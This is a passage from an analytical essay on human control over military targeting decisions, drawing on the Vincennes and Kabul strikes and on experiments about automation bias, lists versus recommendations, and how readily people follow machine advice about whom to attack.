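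Sharkey could fairly object that hardly anyone on the Vincennes deliberated. The captain of the Sides, whose ship was not in the gun battle, considered how close the aircraft would pass, how little damage an F-14 could do to a ship, the absence of radar emissions and the record of earlier flights. He correctly concluded that the aircraft was not a threat, even though his ship had a less capable radar. This supports Sharkey, since it suggests that a calmer officer with similar information judged better. But a rule requiring deliberation would not have stopped the speedboats that the Vincennes was fighting at the time.

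### Kabul

Time pressure is a weaker excuse for the American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, because the people who carried it out had followed the targeted car for about eight hours. Three days before the strike, a bombing at the city's airport had killed 13 American service members and at least 170 other people. At a briefing published by U.S. Central Command (2021), its commander, General Kenneth McKenzie, said more than 60 intelligence reports of imminent threats had come in during the 36 hours before the strike. Many mentioned a white Toyota Corolla.

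As many as six drones were watching a compound linked to the Afghan branch of Islamic State when a white Corolla arrived at 8:52 a.m. The drones followed the car as men got in and out, carried bags and loaded the boot with what the strike team took to be explosives. At 4:53 p.m. the team hit the car with a missile in a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport. The team chose that moment partly to protect bystanders, because the car had stopped. The missile killed three men and seven children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation, and New York Times reporters established from security-camera footage that he and his colleagues had been loading containers of water.

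The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, then reviewed the strike. The public summary, the Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) (CIVCAS means civilian casualties), attributes the deaths to execution errors, confirmation bias and breakdowns in communication, and finds no violation of the laws of war. Janes reported that Said faulted the inference that the intelligence referred to "that house, and that car", rather than the intelligence itself.

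All four weaknesses that Sharkey attributes to automatic reasoning appeared over those eight hours. The team settled on one white Corolla in a city with many of them. They invented an explanation for the containers, much as Sharkey's observer does for the muckrakes. They took the car's movements as confirmation of the intelligence. One of its stops was a compound that McKenzie said "we now know" included an aid organisation's office, which the team presumably did not know at the time.

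McKenzie told reporters that this was "not a rushed strike", but a few minutes later he said that extreme time pressure had left no chance to study the "pattern of life", meaning the usual activity at a place. Both statements can be true, since eight hours is a long time to consider one car but not to learn a neighbourhood's routines. The final minutes, however, were rushed. CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike* reports that video from two minutes before the launch showed a child in the compound, and that no one noticed the child until they reviewed the footage.

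Sharkey might answer that watching a car is different from deliberating about it. Outsiders cannot tell how much the team deliberated, because the full report is secret, as is a second evaluation, the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the August 29, 2021, Strike in Kabul, Afghanistan* (2022). But if only decisions that turn out well count as deliberate, control level 1 is safe by definition and gives a commander no guidance. Sharkey's requirement that the officer know the target's full context has a similar problem, because by his own account of the fourth weakness, people do not notice the evidence they lack. The strike team could therefore have believed in good faith that they met the requirement.

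Said recommended procedures to counter confirmation bias. One possible procedure is the "premortem", which Kahneman and Klein had both endorsed. A team about to act imagines that its decision has ended in disaster, and each member writes down why. Before the Kabul strike, someone might have written that the containers held something harmless, or that a family was behind the wall. The exercise takes only a few minutes, so the team had time for it that afternoon, though the crew of the Vincennes would not have.

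Said also warned against generalising from what he called a "very unique" strike. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* disagrees, arguing that Said's own account raised doubts about the methods behind the whole drone programme. Khan (2021), in *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes*, found flawed intelligence and faulty targeting in years of the military's own files on civilian casualties. These files make it hard to treat the Kabul strike as an isolated case. They can't be used to calculate an error rate, though, because they don't cover strikes that officers rightly called off or that killed only their intended targets.

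### Arkin's case for machines

The roboticist Ronald Arkin saw failures like these as a reason to give machines a larger part in the decision. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he argued that robots could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire until the target is confirmed. Fear and anger do not affect its decisions, and Arkin thought it could also avoid scenario fulfilment, which he illustrated with the Vincennes. He proposed an "ethical governor", a software component that would block any attack that broke its programmed rules.

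Arkin drew on a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq, in which about one in ten soldiers and marines admitted to mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so. He claimed only that robots could do better than people in the same situation, not that they would be perfect. That is a reasonable test, and a defender of control level 1 has to meet it, because the alternative to a machine is a real officer who may be tired and frightened.

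His argument is strongest for the kind of abuse the survey measured. It fits the Vincennes case less well than he supposed. A program that read the altitude correctly would not have reported a descent, but it would still have faced an unidentified aircraft closing on the ship and ignoring radio warnings. Crowe thought the crew would probably have acted the same way even without the F-14 label. Whether a program fired would have depended on the rule someone had written for unidentified aircraft. A program on a crewed ship also could not wait as a robot with nobody aboard could, because waiting would put the crew at risk.

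In Kabul, fear and anger may have affected the team, but its main mistake was to connect a report about a white Corolla to the wrong car. A machine without those emotions could have made the same connection from the same reports and video. Software might have detected the child in the courtyard, but it could have done so while people still chose the target, so the potential for better detection does not justify taking the decision away from them.

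Control level 1 requires a person to deliberate, but how much time that person has, and how good a view, depends largely on earlier decisions. Crowe noted that Aegis lost much of its advantage in warning time when the ship operated close to an airfield, and commanders had chosen to send it there. McKenzie said that later strikes in Afghanistan that were not in self-defence would allow longer study of the target and would probably have to meet a higher standard than the "reasonable certainty" used in Kabul. The danger of waiting also varies. Rogers believed that his crew was in greater danger with every mile the aircraft came closer. In Kabul, American forces had closed the airport gates because of the threat, which presumably made it less dangerous to keep watching the car.

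## Do people judge better when a machine lists options than when it recommends one?

The crew of the Vincennes and the strike team in Kabul chose their targets themselves. When software helps with the choice, Sharkey would let it list targets for a human to choose from (control level 2), but in 2018 he ruled out letting it pick one target for a human to approve (control level 3). This distinction makes sense only if people catch more of a machine's mistakes when they choose from a list. Psychologists and engineers have compared the two kinds of help, though mostly with students and seldom with weapons. The experiment Sharkey relies on came out of a project to design the controls for a cruise missile.

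### The Tomahawk experiment

The US Navy fires Tomahawk missiles at targets on land up to about 1,000 miles away. In the early 2000s it was developing a version that a controller could redirect in flight. It expected strikes of up to 128 missiles and wanted some to circle until a new target appeared, such as an air-defence launcher that reveals its position when it starts transmitting. Someone would then have to decide which missile to send. Cummings and Guerlain tested how much a computer should help with that decision in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*.

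The participants were 64 engineering undergraduates at the University of Virginia, who had about an hour and a half of training and passed a quiz on the symbols. Each student worked two problems on paper. An experimenter described the situation aloud, a projector showed a map, and the student had a printed grid with missiles down the side and targets along the top. The grid showed which missiles could reach a new target and how long the student had to redirect each one. In one of the two problems, the grid also had a small circle beside each candidate missile, shaded from white for a poor fit to black for the best. The student marked a choice while a classmate timed the decision with a stopwatch.

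Half of the students had a piece of intelligence that the computer's formula could not take into account, and this information made a different missile a better choice than the one with the darkest circle.

Students decided much faster with the circles than without them (F(1,62) = 37.1, p < .001), whether or not the recommendation was right. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the circles had no effect. Overall, the circles did not significantly change how often students chose the correct missile (p = .222). But students who had the circles were significantly less accurate when the recommendation was wrong than when it was right (p = .024).

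That last result is weaker evidence of automation bias than it sounds. Both groups had a recommendation, so the comparison does not show that a wrong recommendation is worse than none. The students with the wrong recommendation also had a harder problem, because they had to combine the grid with the extra intelligence. Some might have chosen badly even without the circles. Cummings and Guerlain also used McNemar's test, which is a little odd because the test is meant for paired answers from the same person, and different students seem to have received the right and the wrong recommendations.

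Cummings and Guerlain acknowledge that the test does not establish cause and effect. They took the result as a reason for caution and left the recommendation out of their next prototype, although the computer would still work out which missiles could reach the target.

### How Sharkey uses it

Sharkey's working paper presents the Tomahawk experiment as evidence that control level 3 produces automation bias. He cites Cummings's 2006 article on accountability as the source of the result, but that article contains no results from the experiment, although it discusses automation bias at length. The results are in a conference paper she gave in 2004, which the 2006 article lists among its references.

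The level numbers are easy to confuse. In 2004 Cummings called the plain grid automation level 3, because the computer had narrowed the missiles to a few, and the grid with circles automation level 4. Cummings and Guerlain call the same two versions automation levels 1 and 2. Sharkey attributes the loss of accuracy to operators using "Level 3 control", by which he means control level 3. A reader who then looks up level 3 in Cummings's 2004 paper will find the version without the recommendation.

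The grid with circles also probably does not belong at control level 3, where the program selects one target and the human approves or refuses it. The students could see every candidate and mark any of them, which is closer to choosing from a ranked list at control level 2. The experiment therefore fits Sharkey's warning about ranked lists better than it fits his rejection of control level 3. He could reply that people who follow a highlighted favourite when they can see the alternatives would follow it even more readily if the alternatives were hidden. That is plausible, but Cummings and Guerlain did not test it.

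The students also chose only which missile to send. A mistake would have sent the wrong missile to the right place, and nobody had to judge whether the target was a launcher or a lorry. With only two problems on paper, nobody used the aid long enough to get used to it. People often rely more on an aid after it has been right many times, so the results could understate the bias of an experienced operator.

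### Other comparisons

William Crocoll and Bruce Coury (1990) ran an experiment that was closer to a decision to attack. Participants identified aircraft in a simulated air-defence task. Some were told what an aircraft appeared to be, some received a recommendation on whether to engage it, and some received both. All three kinds of help were useful when accurate. When the help was wrong, performance suffered least among those who had been told only what the aircraft appeared to be.

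But neither form of help was a list. Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman (2007) came closer to testing Sharkey's distinction. They asked 18 people to match enemy targets with friendly units that could fire on them, in a simulation with a short time limit. One aid displayed relevant information, such as distances, without recommending any option. The other three gave advice. One ranked all possible pairings, one showed a shortlist of the best, and one showed only the top-ranked pairing.

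Reliable aids made people faster. When a usually reliable aid made a mistake, people's accuracy fell more with each of the three kinds of advice than with plain information. When the aids were wrong more often, accuracy also fell with plain information.

On Sharkey's scale, the ranked list and the shortlist would be at control level 2 and the single choice at control level 3, yet all three shared the weakness. In this experiment, the harm began once the computer ranked or narrowed the options, even when it still listed several. Rovira and colleagues had only 18 participants and could easily have missed a modest difference between the lists and the single choice. Their result therefore doesn't prove that the two are equally risky, but it doesn't support drawing a line between them either.

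Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder (2001) tested airline pilots in a simulator. Ice on an aircraft's wings and ice on its tail can require opposite responses, so a pilot who misjudges where the ice is can make things worse. One aid showed where the ice was, and another recommended a response. According to Cummings and Guerlain, pilots given accurate advice did better than pilots with no aid, and those given wrong advice did worse. The Tomahawk experiment lacked this comparison. Sarter and Schroeder recommended that aids only present information unless they are perfectly reliable.

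In a 1999 experiment, the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues compared students who had a computer aid with students who had none. All of them watched a set of gauges while keeping a marker on a moving target. The aid announced when a gauge needed attention and told students how to respond. Students with the aid missed about 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed about 3 per cent. The aid also gave some wrong instructions that the gauges contradicted. Cummings reports that 39 of 40 students made errors of commission, which here means following those instructions, and concludes that students almost always did as the computer told them. The figure shows only that nearly all of them followed a wrong instruction at least once.

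We can't tell from Skitka's experiment whether a list is safer than a recommendation, but the missed events suggest that people can overlook what a list leaves out. An officer who receives a list of four suspicious vehicles may stop looking at the rest of the village and fail to notice an ambulance, parked behind one of them, that the software also missed. Forbidding the software from making recommendations wouldn't prevent this.

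### Putting the experiments together

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments that had each compared at least two degrees of automation. They were testing what they call the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. As Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues explain in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, more automation should improve performance while it works and make matters worse when it fails. ("DOA" stands for degree of automation.)

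Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked the versions in each experiment from least to most automated, ranked the results from lowest to highest, and calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation of +1 means that the result always rises with automation, and −1 means that it always falls. The average correlation was +0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for performance after a failure. Operators' awareness of the situation (−0.29) and workload (−0.24) also tended to fall as automation increased.

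Six of the experiments compared an aid that analysed information with one that helped to choose an action. People performed worse after a failure when the aid had helped them choose, with a correlation of −0.90. This is weaker evidence against machine recommendations than the figure suggests, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure, and both came from the same research group in Berlin. "Failure" also meant only that the aid stopped working and people had to carry on by hand. An officer whose screen goes blank knows that something is wrong, but may not realise it when given a confident and mistaken recommendation. Onnasch and colleagues counted following wrong advice as a sign of poor awareness, and the average effect on awareness was smaller and varied a lot between experiments.

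Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, objected that nearly all the evidence came from students doing simple tasks. Only four of the 18 experiments used anyone else. Two tested military personnel on tasks that matched their expertise partly or not at all, one tested air traffic controllers, and one tested airline pilots. Jamieson and Skraaning found little sign of the predicted pattern in these four. They concluded that the model might suit tasks a student can learn in a few hours, but that designers of complex systems should not rely on it.

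That objection is serious, because targeting crews are trained and their work is complex, but it is weaker for recommendations than it first appears. Sarter and Schroeder ran the experiment with airline pilots. Jamieson and Skraaning's table includes its result for routine performance but has no entry for failure, presumably because the aid gave wrong advice and never stopped working. The wrong advice still harmed the pilots' performance, so the study of experts that bears most directly on recommendations supports the warning about them.

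Jamieson and Skraaning followed their critique with an experiment, reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Licensed crews carried out procedures in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant, with varying amounts of automation. As automation increased, the crews' awareness improved and they handled failures no worse.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested their prediction. A valve in the plant failed to close, but the computer system that guided the crews through their procedures kept working, so one would not expect it to make them worse at dealing with the valve. The measure of awareness showed whether operators knew which readings mattered, not whether they knew what the readings were. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment could have missed a real effect, and the operators themselves reported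 more difficulty staying in the loop at higher degrees of automation. The point about the valve seems decisive, at least on the question of bad advice, but it removes a piece of contrary evidence without adding any in favour of the prediction. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for complex work.

Other studies of experts have had mixed results. Balfe, in *Impact of Automation*, tested experienced operators in a realistic simulation at three levels of automation and confirmed some of the laboratory results. Johnson (2025) still cites the 2014 analysis as showing "clear trade-offs", which is a fair description of the laboratory results but too confident a claim about operations rooms.

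Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) addressed a different question in a newer and much larger synthesis of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI systems. On average, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision tasks. When the AI was the better judge, adding a person tended to worsen the result. People can therefore go wrong by rejecting good advice as well as by accepting bad advice. A list with no recommendation protects them from bad advice but also deprives them of good advice.

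### Remedies that researchers have tested

People who follow bad recommendations because they don't check them might do better if they had a reason to check. Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (2000) told some participants in a simulated flight that they would have to justify their performance. Cummings reports that these participants made fewer errors of both omission and commission and performed better overall. The benefit came from making people answerable for their accuracy or overall performance, and an officer who expects questions mainly about missed opportunities would have a different incentive.

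Accountability was less effective with professionals. In an experiment that Mosier, Skitka and colleagues published in 1998, telling airline pilots that they would have to explain their decisions did not reduce their errors. Pilots who already felt responsible for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer mistakes, but experimenters, and perhaps commanders, cannot easily create that attitude.

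Skitka's group found that people working in pairs followed wrong automated instructions and missed unannounced events as often as people working alone. Cummings suggests that people in groups may each feel less responsible, and that designers should therefore involve as few people as possible in a decision. This conflicts with the practice of armed forces, which often treat a second signature as a safeguard. Training people about automation bias reduced errors of commission (following wrong instructions) but not errors of omission (missing unannounced events).

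A different approach is to show people how far to trust the aid in each case. John McGuirl and Sarter (2006) again studied the problem of ice, this time with 30 instructor pilots who each flew 28 approaches in a simulator. Half of the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability. The other half saw a continually updated display of the aid's confidence in its current judgment. The pilots who saw the display stalled less often and were more willing to reverse their first response when it wasn't working.

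Displaying an aid's confidence helps only if that confidence is lower when the aid is wrong. An image classifier trained without images of muckrakes may classify one as a rifle with high confidence, and displaying that confidence would make the mistake more persuasive.

Designers can also show the operator what a recommendation is based on. In *Displaying Contextual Information Reduces the Costs of Imperfect Decision Automation*, Rovira and others did this for a task in which people reassign surveillance aircraft and other sensors at short notice. The added context reduced the harm from bad advice, probably because operators could see when the software had left something out. More of the Tomahawk students might have questioned the ranking if they had seen a note that it ignored recent intelligence.

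*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) found that showing operators what the automation was doing helped them when it controlled individual components, but a further experiment did not find the same benefit when it carried out whole procedures. Vaccaro and colleagues found no reliable gain from explanations or displays of confidence across their much larger set of experiments. These remedies can work in a well-designed system, but a government could not assume that adding an explanation makes a recommendation safe.

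### A rule that allows lists and forbids recommendations

The evidence gives such a rule some support. Wrong recommendations misled people in several experiments, including one with professional pilots, and plain information did less harm than recommendations when the aid was usually right. But Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman's results suggest that the line between control levels 2 and 3 is in the wrong place. A ranked list already contains a recommendation, and a shortlist in effect does too.

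The rule would also be easy to get round. A program could list a single target, or list the truck together with a tree and a water tank. A useful rule would have to require that the list be in no order of preference, that the officer can see what the software excluded and why, and that choosing nothing is as easy as choosing a target. Even then, the labels could mislead the officer by implying a recommendation, for example if one of four unranked vehicles is marked "weapons transport".

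Listing options without a recommendation can also lead to more mistakes. Suppose officers working from a plain list choose correctly 85 per cent of the time. With a recommendation, they choose correctly 95 per cent of the time when it is right and 60 per cent when it is wrong. These figures are invented, but they follow the pattern expected from the lumberjack effect. Officers would then make more correct decisions with recommendations than with a list if the recommendations were right more than about 71 per cent of the time. If the recommendations were right 90 per cent of the time, officers would make an average of 8.5 mistakes per 100 decisions, compared with 15 using the list.

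The recommendation also changes which mistakes the officers make. In the ten cases where the software is wrong, they now make four mistakes instead of 1.5. If those are mostly strikes on civilians, and the mistakes avoided in other cases would mostly have let fighters escape, the officers score better overall but kill more civilians. Average accuracy is therefore not enough to decide whether to allow recommendations. A government would need to know which errors the software makes and how often officers catch them. An enemy could also make those errors more common by learning what fools the software.

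The choice also depends on how much time people have. The clearest benefit in the Tomahawk experiment was speed, which matters much more when a launcher may move within minutes than when a team can watch a building for a week. Rovira's participants also had to decide quickly. Sharkey accepted control level 3 in March 2014 on condition that people had adequate time to deliberate, and these experiments don't test that condition. A direct test would give trained officers the same video and flawed software, vary whether they saw a plain list or one proposed target, and give some of them an hour to decide.

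## How far do people follow machine advice about whom to attack?

In the experiments on lists and recommendations, most participants chose a missile, a friendly unit or a response to ice. Newer experiments ask participants whether a target is an enemy. They answer, receive a machine's answer and then answer again, so researchers can measure how often the machine changes their minds. In one experiment, people changed their answer in two-thirds of the cases where the machine disagreed with them, while wrong advice misled cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in about one case in ten.

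### A robot that disagreed at random

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, put 135 undergraduates in charge of a simulated armed drone. At each of 12 destinations, the student saw eight aerial photographs for about two-thirds of a second each. A tick on a photograph meant enemies and a tilde meant civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the student had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its view, and the student answered again and then either fired a missile or withdrew. Beforehand, the students saw pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike. They also learned that sparing enemies would lead to civilian deaths, so withdrawing also carried a risk.

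The robot disagreed in half of the rounds, whether or not the student was right. When it did, students reversed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time. Their first answers were right in 72.1 per cent of all rounds, but their final answers after a disagreement were right only 53.8 per cent of the time. When the robot agreed, they almost always kept their answer, so their accuracy in those rounds must have stayed about the same. Accuracy over the whole task therefore probably fell by closer to nine percentage points than eighteen.

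A second experiment, with 423 adults online, produced a larger effect. Participants reversed 67.3 per cent of identifications when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent, which is worse than guessing. Accuracy fell because the robot's advice was random. Most first answers were right, so most of the robot's disagreements were wrong. The robot's appearance made little difference, as participants changed 67.9 per cent of answers with a humanoid that talked and gestured and 65.1 per cent with a plain machine that displayed its advice in a text box.

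Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, since the robot had warned people that it could be wrong. They suggest that participants might have worked out from its frequent disagreements that it was faulty, but this would have been difficult. Two independent observers who were each right 72 per cent of the time would disagree in about five rounds out of 12, and this robot disagreed in six. Nobody told the participants afterwards who had been right, and on average they rated their confidence in their first answers at about 55 out of 100. It may have been reasonable for them to defer to a partner that was supposedly programmed for the task. A drone crew that gets no feedback on its strikes has the same difficulty in judging its software.

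The students who changed their answers when the robot disagreed were often unsure. They had rated their confidence at about 49, compared with 66 for those who kept their answers, and they were no more confident after switching. Even so, the robot's disagreement reversed their decisions on whether to fire the missile about as often as it reversed their identifications. In both experiments, people were less willing to abandon a judgment that the target was civilian than one that it was an enemy, so the robot dissuaded them from a strike more easily than it persuaded them to make one.

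Holbrook and colleagues say they tried only to make the stakes feel grave, not to model how armed forces identify targets. They add that the task was not particularly stressful and that future work should include people with relevant expertise, such as soldiers and police officers. The task also relied on memory, which limits the comparison with a real attack. Participants could not look at the symbol again once it had vanished, whereas an officer with live video can recheck the target.

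### Friend or enemy aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person identified ten aircraft, with ten seconds for the easier ones and seven for the harder ones. In the harder rounds, the picture hid one feature completely. An adviser then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and the respondent could change the answer. For the same person, the survey described the adviser as an AI algorithm in some rounds and as a human analyst in others. It also said either that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training or that this was still under way.

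People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. This is far lower than the rates in the drone task, but it includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with them. With two possible answers and random advice, the adviser would have agreed about half the time. If hardly anyone changes an answer that the adviser has just agreed with, people changed their answer in nearly half of the rounds in which the adviser disagreed.

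The well-tested human analyst changed the most answers in this experiment, although people preferred the AI when the adviser was still in training. Machines were therefore not generally more persuasive than humans. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, also found little difference between human and machine advisers. For three months, 62 American military cadets worked in a command simulation with either a robot or a human assistant. Each cadet then decided how deaths in a hypothetical war should be divided between soldiers and civilians. The assistant recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. The robot changed the answers of 20 of its 41 cadets, and the human changed 10 of 21.

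The assistant then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of those 30 cadets changed their answer again. Sixteen returned to their original answer. Every cadet received advice, so we can't rule out that some changed their answers simply because they were asked three times. But if the advice did sway them, part of what researchers call automation bias may be an ordinary willingness to take advice, and replacing the software with a human analyst would not remove it.

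### Cadets and civilians

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the aircraft task with 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured the effect of bad advice using only the easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the aircraft against a guide.

| Measure | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
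| Changed the answer after advice, according to the paper's tables | 23% | 14% |
| Changed the answer after advice, according to its prose | 11.6% | 6.5% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of rounds in which it was wrong (estimate from a regression) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Rejected right AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

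Kahn and colleagues do not explain why their tables and prose give different rates of switching. The prose figures are close to half the table figures for both cadets and the public, which suggests that the two sets count different things. The obvious alternatives would not produce so large a gap. Including the rounds without advice, in which nobody could switch, would lower the rate by only about a ninth. Leaving out the harder rounds would also change it little, since Horowitz and Kahn found that difficulty raised switching by only about three percentage points. Cadets switched less often than the public in both sets of figures.

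Kahn and colleagues' figure of 3.9 per cent for wrong advice is a share of 516 easier rounds. The cadets had five easier rounds each, and an AI gave the advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, so about 524 easier rounds should have had AI advice. The 516 therefore include nearly all of them, even the half in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. The regression leaves out that half, so its estimates of 8.3 and 18.2 per cent are better measures of how often wrong advice succeeded.

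Even these estimates probably understate the difference between the groups, because wrong advice can mislead only someone who starts with the right answer. In the practice rounds, the public got 52 per cent right, barely better than guessing, and the cadets got 77 per cent. If each group did as well in the easier rounds as in practice, wrong advice overturned about 35 per cent of the public's right answers and 11 per cent of the cadets'.

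The figures for rejecting right advice are much less informative. Kahn and colleagues say they looked for AI advice that contradicted the first answer, but only about half of the 524 rounds could have contained any. The 516 must therefore include many rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. They also define following advice as switching to match it, so a cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and kept the answer would count as having rejected right advice. The AI was right in about 258 rounds, and they report 229 rejections, or nearly nine in ten, which is hard to believe unless many of these were agreements. Kahn and colleagues conclude that algorithm aversion is far more common than automation bias, and equally common among cadets and the public, but their data support neither conclusion if they counted this way.

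### When the machine answers first

At control level 3, the officer sees the machine's answer before forming a view. The officer watching the truck near the houses, for example, would first see the label "weapons transport". In the drone and aircraft tasks, people gave their own answer first, so if the machine's answer was different, they knew that one of the two was wrong. An officer who has not yet formed a view doesn't get that warning, because there is no earlier answer to compare with the machine's.

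Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the machine's recommendation, which has reduced overreliance in a task about planning healthy meals. But their own participants had already answered, with no time limit, before the robot spoke. Answering first is therefore not enough when people have no evidence to support their answer.

In *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence*, Klichowski (2020) tested whether people follow an AI's choice when they learn of it before making their own. He told 1,500 people about a fictional app that shows how many Facebook friends a stranger has and when the stranger last posted. From this information alone, they had to decide which of six people in a room was a terrorist. Two of the six were average in both respects, and practically nobody chose either of them unprompted. When Klichowski told other participants that an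 AI had picked one of these two, 35 per cent chose that person.

Klichowski then had 55 students watch a humanoid robot with a police badge and a replica pistol make the same choice. More than 85 per cent agreed with it. This task is closer to approving a machine's nomination, and the result suggests that people will endorse a choice they would rarely make themselves. It is poor evidence of how often officers would endorse such a choice, because the task had no right answer and the students had come to evaluate a robot. The laboratory experiment also had no group that chose without seeing the robot, and Klichowski acknowledges that nobody had replicated the experiments.

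Participants in these experiments also saw one case at a time, and in the aircraft task about half of the advice that confirmed or contradicted their judgment was wrong. An officer might review dozens of nominations in a shift, most of them correct. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. These experiments, like the Tomahawk experiment, may therefore understate how readily an officer would approve a rare bad nomination.

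The participants also faced no enemy who shot at them or disguised fighters as civilians, and a wrong answer had no consequences outside the experiment. Danger might make officers more likely to accept a warning of a threat, as the crew of the Vincennes did. But officers can check a warning by asking colleagues for more information, and they have a reason to do so because they may have to explain a bad strike. How much each of these pressures matters depends on the force's procedures, and armies that have used machine-generated targets in war have reviewed them in very different ways.

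### The moral buffer

An officer who feels less responsible for a decision may also check it less. Cummings argues that a computer can become a "moral buffer", which lets people distance themselves from the harm they cause. Her example is APACHE, a hospital system that helps predict when further treatment would be futile. Its designers meant doctors to consult it, but if it is usually right, an overworked doctor may start to treat its prediction as the decision and feel that the computer turned off the life support. Cummings also criticises a military mission-planning program because its help feature, a cheerful cartoon dog, made planning an attack feel like a game.

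Cummings's argument combines two effects, one of which is distance from the victim. She cites Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, in which an experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. According to Cummings, 70 per cent refused when they could see the victim, and 35 per cent refused when the victim was out of contact. The 70 per cent comes from a version in which participants had to press the victim's hand on to a plate. When the victim was only in the same room, 60 per cent refused. But distance does not distinguish control levels, because a drone pilot who picks a target unaided at control level 1 is as far from the victim as one who approves a machine's choice.

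The other effect is a shift of responsibility to the computer, and this could well be stronger at control level 3. Cummings gives little direct evidence for this shift. In one study she cites, researchers interviewed 29 male computer science students, who held computers at least partly responsible for computer errors. This is evidence about how people assign blame, not about whether they take less care when a computer advises them.

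Researchers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy and elsewhere have begun to test how machine advice affects soldiers. In *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023) showed cadets a radar grid with groups of allied troops and sometimes an enemy. Five allies die if the cadets leave the enemy alone, but an attack may kill any allies nearby. The cadets decide without help, with processed information about the enemy and the risk to allies, or with a recommendation.

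Salatino and colleagues measure cadets' sense of agency, the feeling of causing something through one's own actions. They ask cadets how responsible they feel and how much time they think passed between their action and its result. People tend to judge that interval as shorter when they acted intentionally, so a longer estimate suggests a weaker sense of agency. In a 2012 flight simulation by Bruno Berberian and colleagues, the sense of agency, as measured by time estimates, fell as automation increased.

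In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), the same group then tested whether the "moral behaviour" of an AI affected cadets who were playing drone operators. Cadets took less explicit responsibility when they worked with either of two AIs, but the time estimates showed a stronger sense of agency in morally difficult situations. These results are compatible because the first concerns the presence of an AI and the second the difficulty of the choice. Together they suggest that an officer could feel closely involved in a hard decision and still regard the AI as sharing responsibility for it.

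The drop in stated responsibility is the best evidence so far for Cummings's buffer among military personnel, but it may be reasonable. Someone who acts on advice may be right to think that the adviser, or whoever supplied it, shares the blame. The belief becomes dangerous if it makes the officer less careful. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's flight simulation gives some reason to worry that it does, since people who expected to have to justify their performance made fewer errors with automation.

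The way people describe software may also affect whom they blame. *Exploring human-autonomous interactions* (Lo Bue, Prével and Salatino, 2026) describes an experiment by Petersen and Almor in which some readers learned that "Dr. AI" had advised a course of action that caused harm, and others that someone had used an AI system to advise it. The wording changed how readers assigned responsibility, but had less influence on those familiar with such systems.

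### Training and knowledge of the system

Overreliance varies too much between groups and tasks to be a fixed human trait. It depends partly on whether people can check the answer and how well they do the task themselves. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people who got every practice round wrong later switched their answers in more than 25 per cent of rounds with AI advice, compared with 18 per cent of rounds for people who got every practice round right.

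Horowitz and Kahn measured general knowledge of AI with an index that combined knowledge, familiarity and experience. People in the middle of the index were the most likely to switch on AI advice, with an estimated chance of 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent at the bottom and 16 per cent at the top. They compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. They suggest that beginners distrust AI, people with some knowledge trust it too much, and the best informed trust it about the right amount.

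The rate of switching alone cannot show how well people used AI advice. The best informed switched least, so by that measure they were more averse to AI than the beginners. Whether the switches were improvements is better evidence. Among people who had done badly during practice, the share of switches from a wrong answer to a right one rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as their AI background increased. The results for the best informed also rest on few people, since only 25 of the roughly 9,000 respondents answered both knowledge questions fully correctly.

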